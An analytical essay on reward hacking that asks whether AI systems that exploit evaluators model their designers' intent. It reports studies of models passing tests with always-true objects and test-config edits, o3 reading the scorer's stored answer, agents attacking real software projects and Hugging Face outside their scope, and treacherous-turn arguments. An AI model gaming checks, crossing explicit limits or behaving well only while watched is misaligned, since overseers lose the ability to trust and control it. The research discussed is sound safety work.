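To report a failure that may have both causes, engineers should test the effect of removing each one separately. They first remove the suspected learned cause, for instance by retraining on corrected data, and repeat the same search. They then restore the learned cause and replace the search with single draws from the reference policy.

| Learned cause removed, search kept | Learned cause kept, search removed | Report as |
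|---|---|---|
| Failure disappears | Failure remains | A learned shortcut |
| Failure remains | Failure disappears | An exploit that depends on search |
| Failure disappears | Failure disappears | A mixed case in which both causes are necessary |
| Failure remains | Failure remains | Either cause is enough, or the real cause is something else |

If a change reduces the failure without eliminating it, the report should give the rates before and after the change instead of assigning the case to one row. It should also name the system and training stage each cause belongs to. For example, a reward model's preference for long answers is a learned shortcut, while the long answers of a policy trained against that model can be a mixed case.

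When learned bias and search both contribute to an exploit, a report on the case should state how often the model produced the exploit before the search, how often the evaluator wrongly accepts it, how often the evaluator accepts ordinary outputs, and how many outputs the search sampled. If one exploit replaced another during training, the report should give these figures for both. A report on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Countdown-Code* might begin: "Fine-tuning on data in which 1.2% of the examples were cheats left the cheating rate near zero, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 96%. Without the cheats in the data, the same reinforcement learning left the cheating rate near zero."

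## How to tell whether a system models what its designers intended

Counting rewarded responses can show how a model acquired an exploit, but not whether the model represents it as an exploit. One model might write the always-true sorting program as if it were a clever solution, while another represents that nobody wanted it. Developers can look for this difference in a model's reasoning, answers, internal activations and behavior, but any of these can mislead.

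### The parts of intent-modeling

Intent-modeling has three parts:

- representing the intended task, which lets a system tell work that does the task from work that doesn't
- predicting what the evaluator accepts
- seeing the gap between them, which means recognizing that the evaluator would accept a particular piece of work even though it fails the task

To test the parts separately, developers need examples where the evaluator's result doesn't match how well the task was done. Suppose a test suite for sorting programs has a time limit that only some correct programs meet.

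| Program | Sorts correctly | Test suite accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and fast | Yes | Yes |
| Honest but slow | Yes | No |
| Always-true | No | Yes |
| Returns the list unchanged | No | No |

Developers might ask a system which of these programs sort correctly. A system that had learned only to predict test results would be right about the first and last, but it would reject the slow program and approve the always-true one. A system that had learned only to judge correctness would answer well, but it would expect the test results to match its answers.

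A system can correctly judge whether a program passes the test suite and whether it does what the designers intended, yet not notice when the two answers differ, because it never compares them. Developers can test whether it makes this comparison by asking it which program the test suite wrongly accepts.

Caring about intent is separate from all three parts. Here, a system cares if its designers' wishes change what it does when the evaluator would reward something else. A system can represent those wishes perfectly and still cheat. One that never cheats may care, or it may never have found an exploit.

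### Three measurements of one training run

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on flawed rewards can teach a model to treat the evaluator as distinct from the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this capability, which they call PRIME, as it developed. They used reinforcement learning to train seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on programming problems. The main results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct.

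The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite. Three exploits could make incorrect programs pass: an object that compares equal to everything, an early exit, and a change to the test framework's configuration file. A complete test suite supplied the true score, which the main training runs did not use. The models received only the problem statements, without tests or hints about exploits. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy and below 10% on the complete suite.

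PRIME has three components. Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program does the task, and proxy recognition is predicting what the evaluator will accept. Exploit reasoning asks for slightly more than seeing the gap, because the model also has to identify the mechanism that lets a program pass while failing the task. Beigi and colleagues measured each component in three ways:

- **Visible reasoning.** Two language-model judges read what the model wrote before each solution during training and scored each component from 0 to 5.
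- **Direct questions.** Saved copies of the model answered one question per component about a fixed set of programs, without seeing test results or earlier reasoning. The same judges scored the answers.
- **Activation probes.** The researchers recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each question, just before it answered. For each component, they averaged the activations that preceded answers scoring 4 or 5 and subtracted the average for answers scoring 0 or 1. The difference is a direction, and an activation's probe score is how far it extends along that direction.

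The researchers computed the directions once, from the copy at step 200, and applied them unchanged to the other copies. They also kept the set of programs fixed, because if they had recorded activations while the model wrote its own code, the probe might simply have detected whichever exploit the model was writing.

### The order of onset

The components appeared in the same order in the direct questions and the activations.

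| Component | Onset in direct questions | Onset in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 103 | Step 96 |

Sustained hacking began at step 164, the first of two consecutive checks at which at least 25% of the model's outputs were hacks. The hack rate later approached 65%. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and fell to 12% by the end, while the proxy pass rate rose to 86%.

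Beigi and colleagues also computed a combined score, the share of known hacks for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three components. The score passed 35% at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It helped forecast hacking even among copies that hacked less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, the hack rate was 5% for copies with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

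Model size also mattered. At the end of training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a combined score of 10%, compared with 78% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 65%. Because the smaller model is also less capable overall, this result cannot show that it rarely hacked because it did not detect the gap.

### A clear verdict can be wrong

The early appearance of correctness self-assessment is easy to misread. Beigi and colleagues also classified the model's reasoning about a fixed set of known hacks. The remaining cases in the table were uncertain.

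| Reasoning about known hacks | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the program correct | 82% | 53% | 14% |
| Acknowledges that it is incorrect | 11% | 34% | 74% |

Correctness self-assessment had its onset at step 27, yet at step 40 the model called most of the hacks correct in its reasoning. The judges were instructed to reward a clear verdict with specific reasons, whether or not the verdict was right, so a model that argued confidently that the always-true program sorts lists could score 5. The onset therefore shows that the model had begun to give verdicts, but not that it represented the task accurately.

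The instructions for proxy recognition also give higher scores for detail, not accuracy. A high score for exploit reasoning is harder to get without seeing the gap, because it requires a specific account of how a program could pass and still fail the task. Step 103 is therefore a better estimate than step 27 of when the model began to see the gap.

A model can also favor an exploit before it acknowledges that anything is wrong. In an example from the study, the model wrote an honest sorting solution at step 20. At step 40 it switched to an object that equals everything, reasoning that this would ensure equality with the target. It used the same exploit at step 80 but was unsure whether it counted. It used the exploit again at step 140, this time stating that it did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

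Exploit reasoning did precede sustained hacking, but the threshold for "sustained" is high, so hacks could make up a tenth of all outputs and earn rewards without reaching it. The early hacks may have helped teach the model about the gap, rather than knowledge of the gap leading to the hacks.

The fall from 82% to 14% also needs a control, because a model that had become more critical of every program would show the same change. Developers who repeat the measurement should count how often the model calls honest programs incorrect, and include honest programs that the proxy rejects.

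### When the reward changes

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In three copies, they blocked two of the exploits and left the third. Hacking moved to the remaining exploit, which made up 49% to 61% of outputs after 60 steps. Moving to the nearest unblocked strategy does not require a model of anyone's intent. But the model's answers about the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased, which suggests the change involved more than a shift in habits.

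Another copy trained on the true score. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while its combined score stayed at about 73%. The correct reward reduced the model's hacking but hardly changed what it could explain about exploits. This is the study's clearest evidence that seeing the gap is separate from acting on it.

After 80 steps of correct rewards, the researchers restored the flawed reward. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model's preserved ability to reason about exploits may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that it still hacked 3% of the time, so it earned rewards for hacking as soon as the flaw returned. The original model had probably hacked far less often.

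A copy trained on random rewards lost most of the capability. Its combined score fell from 74% to about 15% in 70 steps.

Llama 3 8B Instruct also showed that a model can see an exploit without using it. It had the highest combined score in the comparison of model families, at 82%, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models, at 48%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

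### Removing a direction from the activations

A probe can detect information that a model never uses. To test whether their directions affected behavior, Beigi and colleagues removed them while the model worked. If h is the activation and v the direction for one component, the altered activation is

h′ = h − α(v·h/|v|²)v,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. At α = 1, nothing of h remains along v.

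Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions computed from shuffled labels did. Accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered that accuracy to 44%. The drop in hacking was therefore not just a loss of programming skill.

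It is less certain what the directions represent. Removing them also reduced the number of programs that passed the proxy's tests and did part of the real task, and increased the number that failed the proxy. If the directions represented the gap between the proxy and the real task, removing them should mainly affect hacks. This pattern fits a more general representation of how to satisfy the tests, which is closer to predicting the evaluator.

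The labels add to the doubt, because the probes learned to separate detailed answers from vague ones and so may partly track whether the model is about to answer decisively. On types of exploit left out when the directions were computed, they still ranked an answer that scored at least 4 above one that scored lower 81% to 86% of the time. This shows that they had not memorized particular exploits, but it doesn't rule out a general signal of decisiveness. Developers could label the examples by whether each program really works, then check the probe on programs that satisfy the evaluator but not the task, or the reverse.

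### Questions that supply the answer

About a third (32.7%) of the exploit reasoning that direct questions elicited was missing from the model's visible reasoning during training. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that visible reasoning leaves out part of what a model represents.

Some of the difference may come from the questions. One asked whether there was a concrete way the program could pass a proxy evaluator despite failing the intended task. A model that had never considered such a gap might find one after reading that question. The activation probes can't rule this out, because the researchers recorded the activations on the same questions. A more neutral question, such as what the developers would think of the program, would reveal less of the answer.

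### Asking o3 about its own cheating

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put a more neutral question to a widely used model, OpenAI's o3. METR had asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing the result. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the running time.

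METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. After cheating on some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes". The same model may therefore represent the difference between its behavior and the user's intention for one exploit but not for another, so developers should test each exploit separately.

METR contrasts o3 with the boat-racing agent that drove in circles to collect bonus points. That agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game meant or how people wanted it to play, so it could not have represented the difference between earning points and playing as intended.

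The program also contained evidence that did not depend on questioning o3. According to o3's comments in the code, the program would run a real computation outside the scoring system. Code that behaves differently when it is being scored suggests that the system that wrote it distinguishes between what the scorer accepts and what a user needs.

METR also tested whether reminding o3 of the designers' wishes would change its behavior on a different task. It ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often the first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results.

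| Added to the prompt | Planned to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, even the difference between 95% and 70% could be chance. None of the reminders clearly helped, so ignorance of the designers' wishes is an unlikely explanation. METR suggests that models may instead treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. It also concedes that the Alzheimer's prompt probably looked contrived to the model.

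A better test of caring is to set the user's wishes against the evaluator's and see which the model follows. Rogero describes such an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grader prefers, then observed what it did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favored the grader, and more so at later stages of training. The researchers had supplied the assumptions, so o3 is less likely to have done this out of ignorance of what users wanted.

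### Acting and answering from the same point

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared a model's answers with its actions in the same situation. In July 2026 it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network, but the test computers also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

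Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the code. Models often continue long tasks from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers could edit that summary. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some trials Mythos 5 then continued the task, while a simulator without internet access produced the results of its actions. In others it answered questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

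With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall as the researchers added more clarifications. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting trials in which it only prepared an attack. Such rates depend on where in the transcript a replay starts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

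The researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 then attacked in only 3 of 25 trials, so it could usually act on what the summary contained. Without that instruction, it did not infer from the facts that made the attack wrong that it should not attack.

The mismatch between answers and actions could have several causes. Mythos 5 may have represented the harm while it worked but given it too little weight, or it may not have considered the harm until someone asked. The models that attacked reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of their attack transcripts.

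In 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios from the same investigation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2% of transcripts. When the researchers asked afterward what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers said it was at least partly an alignment test. Because the question itself can prompt such an answer, the answer is weak evidence about what influenced the model during the task.

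Mythos 5 may also have held a false belief, since it often said that the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it mentioned the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, but many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Even in trials with all 16 clarifications, the model gave this answer more often as the task went on.

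Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favored conclusions that let the model finish its task, but acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. If they are right, representing intent and caring about it are hard to separate in this case, because the model's drive to finish the task distorted its representation of intent.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers phrased the question. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. Developers should phrase the question in several ways before they conclude that a model acted against its own judgment.

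Good behavior needs the same scrutiny. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target 60% of the time, Opus 5 did so 1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. When Opus 5 didn't try, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so its lack of attempts is poor evidence that the limits of the task influenced its decisions.

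### What visible reasoning leaves out

A model writes its visible reasoning without being asked about the gap, so no leading question shapes the answer. But the reasoning may omit what caused the behavior. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, leaving 28% without one. Models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving in these rationales, so even a detailed rationale may not mention a gap.

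False justifications can also mislead anyone who monitors the reasoning. When Anthropic analyzed earlier cybersecurity incidents, it found that its models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

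The reliability of visible reasoning probably depends on the exploit. METR (2025) also tested models that received clues to the answers. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. Therefore, if an exploit takes many steps of planning and the model's written reasoning doesn't mention them, that is fairly good evidence that the model did not plan them. Such an omission is much weaker evidence about a simple habit, such as always choosing option A, because the habit needs no written reasoning.

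Developers can combine the measurements for each exploit. They can look for unprompted signs that the system models what its designers intended, such as remarks in its reasoning, or code that behaves differently when it is being scored. They can also give the system a reminder that plainly states what the designers want.

| Identifies the gap when asked | Unprompted signs of the gap | A reminder stops the exploit | Likely reading |
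|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No evidence of intent-modeling |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model can work out the gap but does not use it unprompted |
| Yes | No | No | The model may ignore the gap, or see it only when asked |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model sees the gap but gives the designers' wishes too little weight |

A reminder should state what the designers want without naming the exploit. If it names the exploit, a model could comply by avoiding that one behavior, without representing why anyone objects to it.

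## Whether exploits that need strong search come with intent-modeling

A system can find an exploit that needs strong search without modeling what its designers wanted, and the reverse is also possible, although the two probably occur together more often than they would by chance. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | No sign of intent-modeling | Signs of intent-modeling |
|---|---|---|
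| Little search | A game-playing agent runs past the coin to the end of the level | A language model raises concerns about a prohibited action, then takes it |
| Strong search | An evolved circuit picks up radio signals instead of producing a signal of its own | Hundreds of agents spend days looking for a way around an evaluator, and write that this is out of scope |

An exploit's row depends on the reference policy, so it can differ between models. The columns show only what evidence exists, so a system in the left column may still represent something that nobody has measured.

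### Strong search without intent-modeling

Evolutionary algorithms are the clearest case of search without intent-modeling. They keep a population of candidate designs, score each one with a formula called a fitness function, and copy the best ones with small random changes. After many generations, the designs can score very well, though nothing in this procedure represents the researcher who wrote the formula. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", yet presents 32 cases in which evolution in computers surprised the people running it.

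*AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They supplied components such as transistors and a board of programmable switches, but left out the capacitors that an oscillator normally needs to keep time. The fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable output, oscillating near 25,000 cycles per second, and keeping that frequency steady.

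Evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an antenna. The evaluator sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady for that long.

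An engineer who wanted to cheat this way would need to know what the evaluator measured and for how long. Evolution could find the exploit without this knowledge because selection kept whatever scored well. The number of circuits it had to try is harder to judge, but it may be far smaller than the rarity of the final design suggests, because the fitness function rewarded even noise and so let the search build on partial success.

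Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm to train a very small controller for the video game Doom. To save computation, they trained it inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting during some runs and made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving that way doesn't have these effects in the real game. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which contains much more than a player sees on the screen. This made the simulator's errors easier to find, but it gave the controller no information about what Ha and Schmidhuber wanted.

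A case from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, gives better evidence that the strength of the search mattered. Klissarov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The evaluator recorded success in 40% of attempts, far more than the researchers expected, but the agent never left the first level. Instead, it hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This caused hallucinations in which every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the evaluator recorded a success.

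Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit in the same environment. The researchers suspect that their algorithm explored more deeply because it gave the agent extra rewards for whatever a language model rated as progress in the game. If so, a rough model of good play strengthened the search that found the exploit. But that model was part of the reward, and nothing suggests that the agent itself represented what the designers meant by reaching the Oracle.

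Even an exploit that deceives people doesn't have to involve a model of them. In another experiment in the collection, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot hand and chose the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This required only that people prefer such clips and that the training algorithm reinforce the behavior they preferred.

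Language models make such cases harder to classify. One system used a language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the labeler included those skills in its labels. The generator may have represented this weakness in the labeler. But the archive had room for any puzzle with a new combination of labels, so selection could also have favored the false comments even if the generator did not represent the weakness. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the labeler only the code.

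Best-of-n separates search from intent-modeling most cleanly, because the model's knowledge stays fixed as n grows, but its results can still mislead. Suppose that a quarter of the always-true sorting programs contain a comment saying that the trick doesn't sort anything, and that no other programs do. The evaluator ignores comments. One draw in 800 has such a comment, but about 25% of the programs selected by best-of-1,000 have one. Developers who read only the selected programs could wrongly conclude that stronger search had made the model more aware of the gap between the test suite and the task.

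### Intent-modeling with little search

A capable language model can take an obvious exploit immediately and still be able to say that nobody wants it. In its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the exercise or takes an action the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them.

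An explicit rule makes intent easier to model, because the system only has to read the rule instead of working out what the designers would object to. These cases therefore show less understanding than if the models had inferred the limits themselves, but they do show that a model can represent a limit and cross it.

METR's tests of o3 indicate that an exploit can take very little search to find. On one task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of its first responses, so the exploit needed only about a third of a bit of selection. Reminding o3 of the designer's wishes did not clearly reduce the hacking.

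Reminders sometimes work better. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI agents cheat. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the center, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control this tendency. Such an instruction doesn't explain what counts as a model's own work, so a model that stops cheating because of it could probably already tell honest work from cheating, but didn't act on the difference until reminded.

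### Neither, and both

Ordinary shortcuts need neither a strong search nor a model of intent. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is one example. Another comes from a 2021 NetHack competition. Agents win NetHack too rarely for winning to be a useful reward, so developers commonly train them on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of progressing. *AI Finds A Way* says that these agents did not know the behavior was undesirable.

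Some solutions in this group look too ingenious to belong in it. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of walking, including ones in which its feet rarely touched the ground. They assumed it could not move without using its feet. Then they removed a rule that ended each trial when the torso dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its feet off the ground almost all the time. The old rule had prevented this solution, which apparently took little search to find.

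The July 2026 incident combined strong search with intent-modeling. OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark with many impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the evaluator worked. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

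### Why the two tend to occur together

The simplest explanation for a link between strong search and intent-modeling is capability. A more capable system can find and compare more options, and it usually knows more about people and what they mean by their instructions. For example, Beigi and colleagues found that a larger model explained exploits better and used them more often.

Suppose that half of a group of systems are capable. Each capable system has an 80% chance of searching hard enough to find rare exploits and, independently, an 80% chance of modeling intent. For the other systems, both chances are 20%. Among the systems that search hard, 68% will model intent, compared with 32% of those that don't. An engineer who knows only that a system searched hard would be right to consider intent-modeling more likely. But if the engineer already knows how capable the system is, the strength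 of its search adds no information about whether it models intent.

Knowledge of the evaluator also reduces the amount of search a system needs. Suppose a system can choose among 4,096 tricks against a test suite, only one of which works. If it chooses at random each time, it needs 4,096 attempts on average, which is 12 bits of selection. If it knows that the test suite checks whether two values are equal, it may be able to narrow the choice to the 16 tricks that affect such a check. It then needs 16 attempts on average, or 4 bits of selection, which is 8 bits fewer than without that knowledge.

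Intent-modeling makes search harder to measure. The better a system understands the evaluator, the more often it will find a working exploit, and the less search that exploit will appear to need. That understanding may itself have come from a long search during training, so engineers who measure only the final model could see intent-modeling with little search, even though the two had developed together.

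In this example, only knowledge of the evaluator reduces the search needed. The Doom controller had such knowledge, because it had access to the simulator's internal state, but it had no model of intent. Knowing the intended task can help indirectly, by letting a system recognize that it can't do the task honestly and should work on an exploit instead. Many agents in the July 2026 incident had concluded that their tasks were impossible.

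False beliefs about the evaluator can make a search longer. The agents found a much simpler exploit within hours, but they thought the evaluator would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent much of their later search trying to get past that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, there was no such check, and the simpler exploit would have earned full marks.

### Two kinds of context change

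Arbital's article on context disasters gives two main reasons why an AI that behaves well during development may do harm later. The AI may gain new options, or it may have been behaving well on purpose. Only the second reason requires the AI to have a model of the programmers.

The article describes an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. As it becomes more capable, it can also give people heroin, or fill the galaxies with tiny molecular smiley faces. These new options are enough to make its best way of producing smiles harmful, even if it has no idea what its programmers think.

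Suppose the AI understands people well enough to predict that its programmers would object to heroin and change its goal. It may then avoid heroin and behave as reassuringly as it can until it is too powerful to stop. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls this a treacherous turn.

Suppose the AI can get 100 smiles by working well or 10,000 by handing out heroin. If it ignores how the programmers would react, it will choose heroin. But if it predicts that heroin would lead them to change its goal, while good behavior would leave it a 10% chance of producing a million smiles later, it will behave well, because that has an expected total of 100,100 smiles. In this example, a better model of the programmers prevents an early exploit that would have warned them.

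Arbital also states the difference formally. Let V measure what people really value, with zero as the outcome if nobody runs the AI. In both cases, the programmers expect the AI's early behavior to lead to a V above zero, but the policy the AI later chooses from a wider range leads to a V below zero. The cases differ in the AI's own early forecast of V, which is above zero if new options are the cause and already below zero if the AI is behaving well on purpose. The two cases therefore look the same from outside until the harm occurs.

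For this reason, Arbital argues that good behavior over a short period is poor evidence about an AI that plans strategically. It compares the AI to a con man waiting to steal ten billion dollars. He would hand over five-dollar bills beforehand, but so would an honest person, so we can't tell from this which he is. Records of the AI's reasoning could be better evidence, especially if they captured its first intention to hide something.

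Good behavior that ends when testing ends can also have a simpler cause, which is how developers select models. Suppose developers train 100 models and discard every one that exploits the evaluator on their test tasks. Five of the remaining models use an exploit, but only on tasks that the developers never test. These five pass every test and use the exploit afterward, as a deliberate deceiver would, but they don't need a model of the developers to do so.

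Engineers can try to separate these explanations by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the signs that someone is watching. Failures that depend on the task should continue at about the same rate, but if the model is behaving well strategically, failures should become more common when it has reason to think nobody will notice. The test can miss a deceptive model that recognizes it is being tested.

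### Would a system that understands intent still exploit?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that many well-known stories about dangerous AI contradict themselves. In one, an AI programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds it inconsistent that an AI could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet believe that benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He cites a similar objection by Bill Hibbard to Yudkowsky's story about smiley faces, that an AI able to control the galaxy should be able to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

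Loosemore's main argument is that an advanced AI would know it can make mistakes, because its knowledge can become outdated, its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, and limited resources sometimes cut its reasoning short. If its programmers told it that the drip was not what they meant, it should therefore suspect an error in its reasoning or its design. The stories work only if the AI treats its conclusions as final, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A system that followed this doctrine while knowing it could make mistakes would contain a contradiction, and he expects the system would redesign itself to remove it.

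He associates the doctrine with an imagined type of AI that reasons with explicit logical statements and maximizes a numerical score for how good each outcome is. He contrasts this with systems in which many weak constraints act at once, as they do in neural networks and, in his view, in human minds. Such a system would consider a lot of context, so one badly written goal would be less likely to override everything else.

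Defenders of the stories reply that the AI need not be mistaken about any fact. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains that, in Yudkowsky's view, the AI would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It would pursue the goal anyway because they had not built it to do what they want. Intelligence guarantees that an AI knows what someone wants, but not that it has that as a goal.

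Two hypothetical AIs show where the disagreement lies. Both start out thinking there is a 5% chance that people don't want the drip, and raise it to 99% when people protest. One AI maximizes measured pleasure. The drip increases that measure whatever people say, so the protest doesn't change its plan. The other AI maximizes what people want, counting the drip as +100 if they want it and −1,000 if they don't. After the protest, the expected value of its plan falls from 45 to −989, so it stops. Both AIs accept that they were wrong about people's wishes, but they act differently because only the second has a goal that depends on those wishes.

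The defenders also argue that programmers have to give an AI its goal before it is intelligent enough to understand what they meant, so they can't rely on its later intelligence to write that goal for them. Telling the AI to do what they mean doesn't solve this, because they must specify that instruction correctly too. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is to satisfy the programmers with its code, and which does so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore objects that an AI that had to check with its programmers before acting would have asked them before rewiring anyone. He is right about that rule, but his objection assumes that the programmers have already made the AI follow it.

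The reply answers the charge of contradiction but doesn't show that such an AI is likely. It assumes that programmers write down a goal and the AI maximizes it. Today's language models are instead neural networks that learn their behavior from human text and later training, and in that respect they resemble the design Loosemore preferred. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol took actions after raising concerns about them, so this kind of design does not ensure that a system acts on what it understands.

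Training can change that behavior without removing the understanding. When Beigi and colleagues switched one model to a correct reward, it largely stopped hacking but could still explain the exploits. Loosemore's position is therefore too strong as a prediction about every intelligent system, but it is more plausible as a description of what developers might achieve through training.

### Cheating rates in current models

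The most capable models should cheat least if understanding intent is enough to prevent exploits, and most if capability mainly makes exploits easier to find. The security startup Gray Swan released measurements of cheating in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across 25 scenarios. The table converts some of the published rates into the search needed to find a case of cheating.

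| Model | Cheating rate | Bits of selection | Draws for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7.0 | 87 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 4.6 | 17 |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.7 | 1 |

These conversions assume that each draw comes from a randomly chosen scenario. An average of 0.8% could also mean that a model cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In that scenario, four draws would be enough for an even chance of at least one cheat.

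GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so its low rate is evidence against the idea that more capable models must cheat more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the agents in the July 2026 incident, and five months later OpenAI models took the four lowest places in Gray Swan's ranking. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer can evidently produce newer models that don't cheat often.

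The results support Loosemore less than they seem to, because a cheating rate doesn't show whether a model represents intent, and the developers trained their models differently. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often learn reward hacking in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check without doing the task. A low cheating rate may therefore come from better evaluators during training, or from direct training against cheating, rather than better understanding.

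Strong models may also cheat less because they can do more tasks honestly. Earlier experiments found more cheating on harder tasks, even when the exploits were no easier to find. An example from Minecraft shows how skill can make an exploit unattractive without any model of intent. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate human players, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent found a glitch that displayed a crafting table in its inventory without making one. This earned the reward, but the agent couldn't use the table to go on to make a pickaxe.

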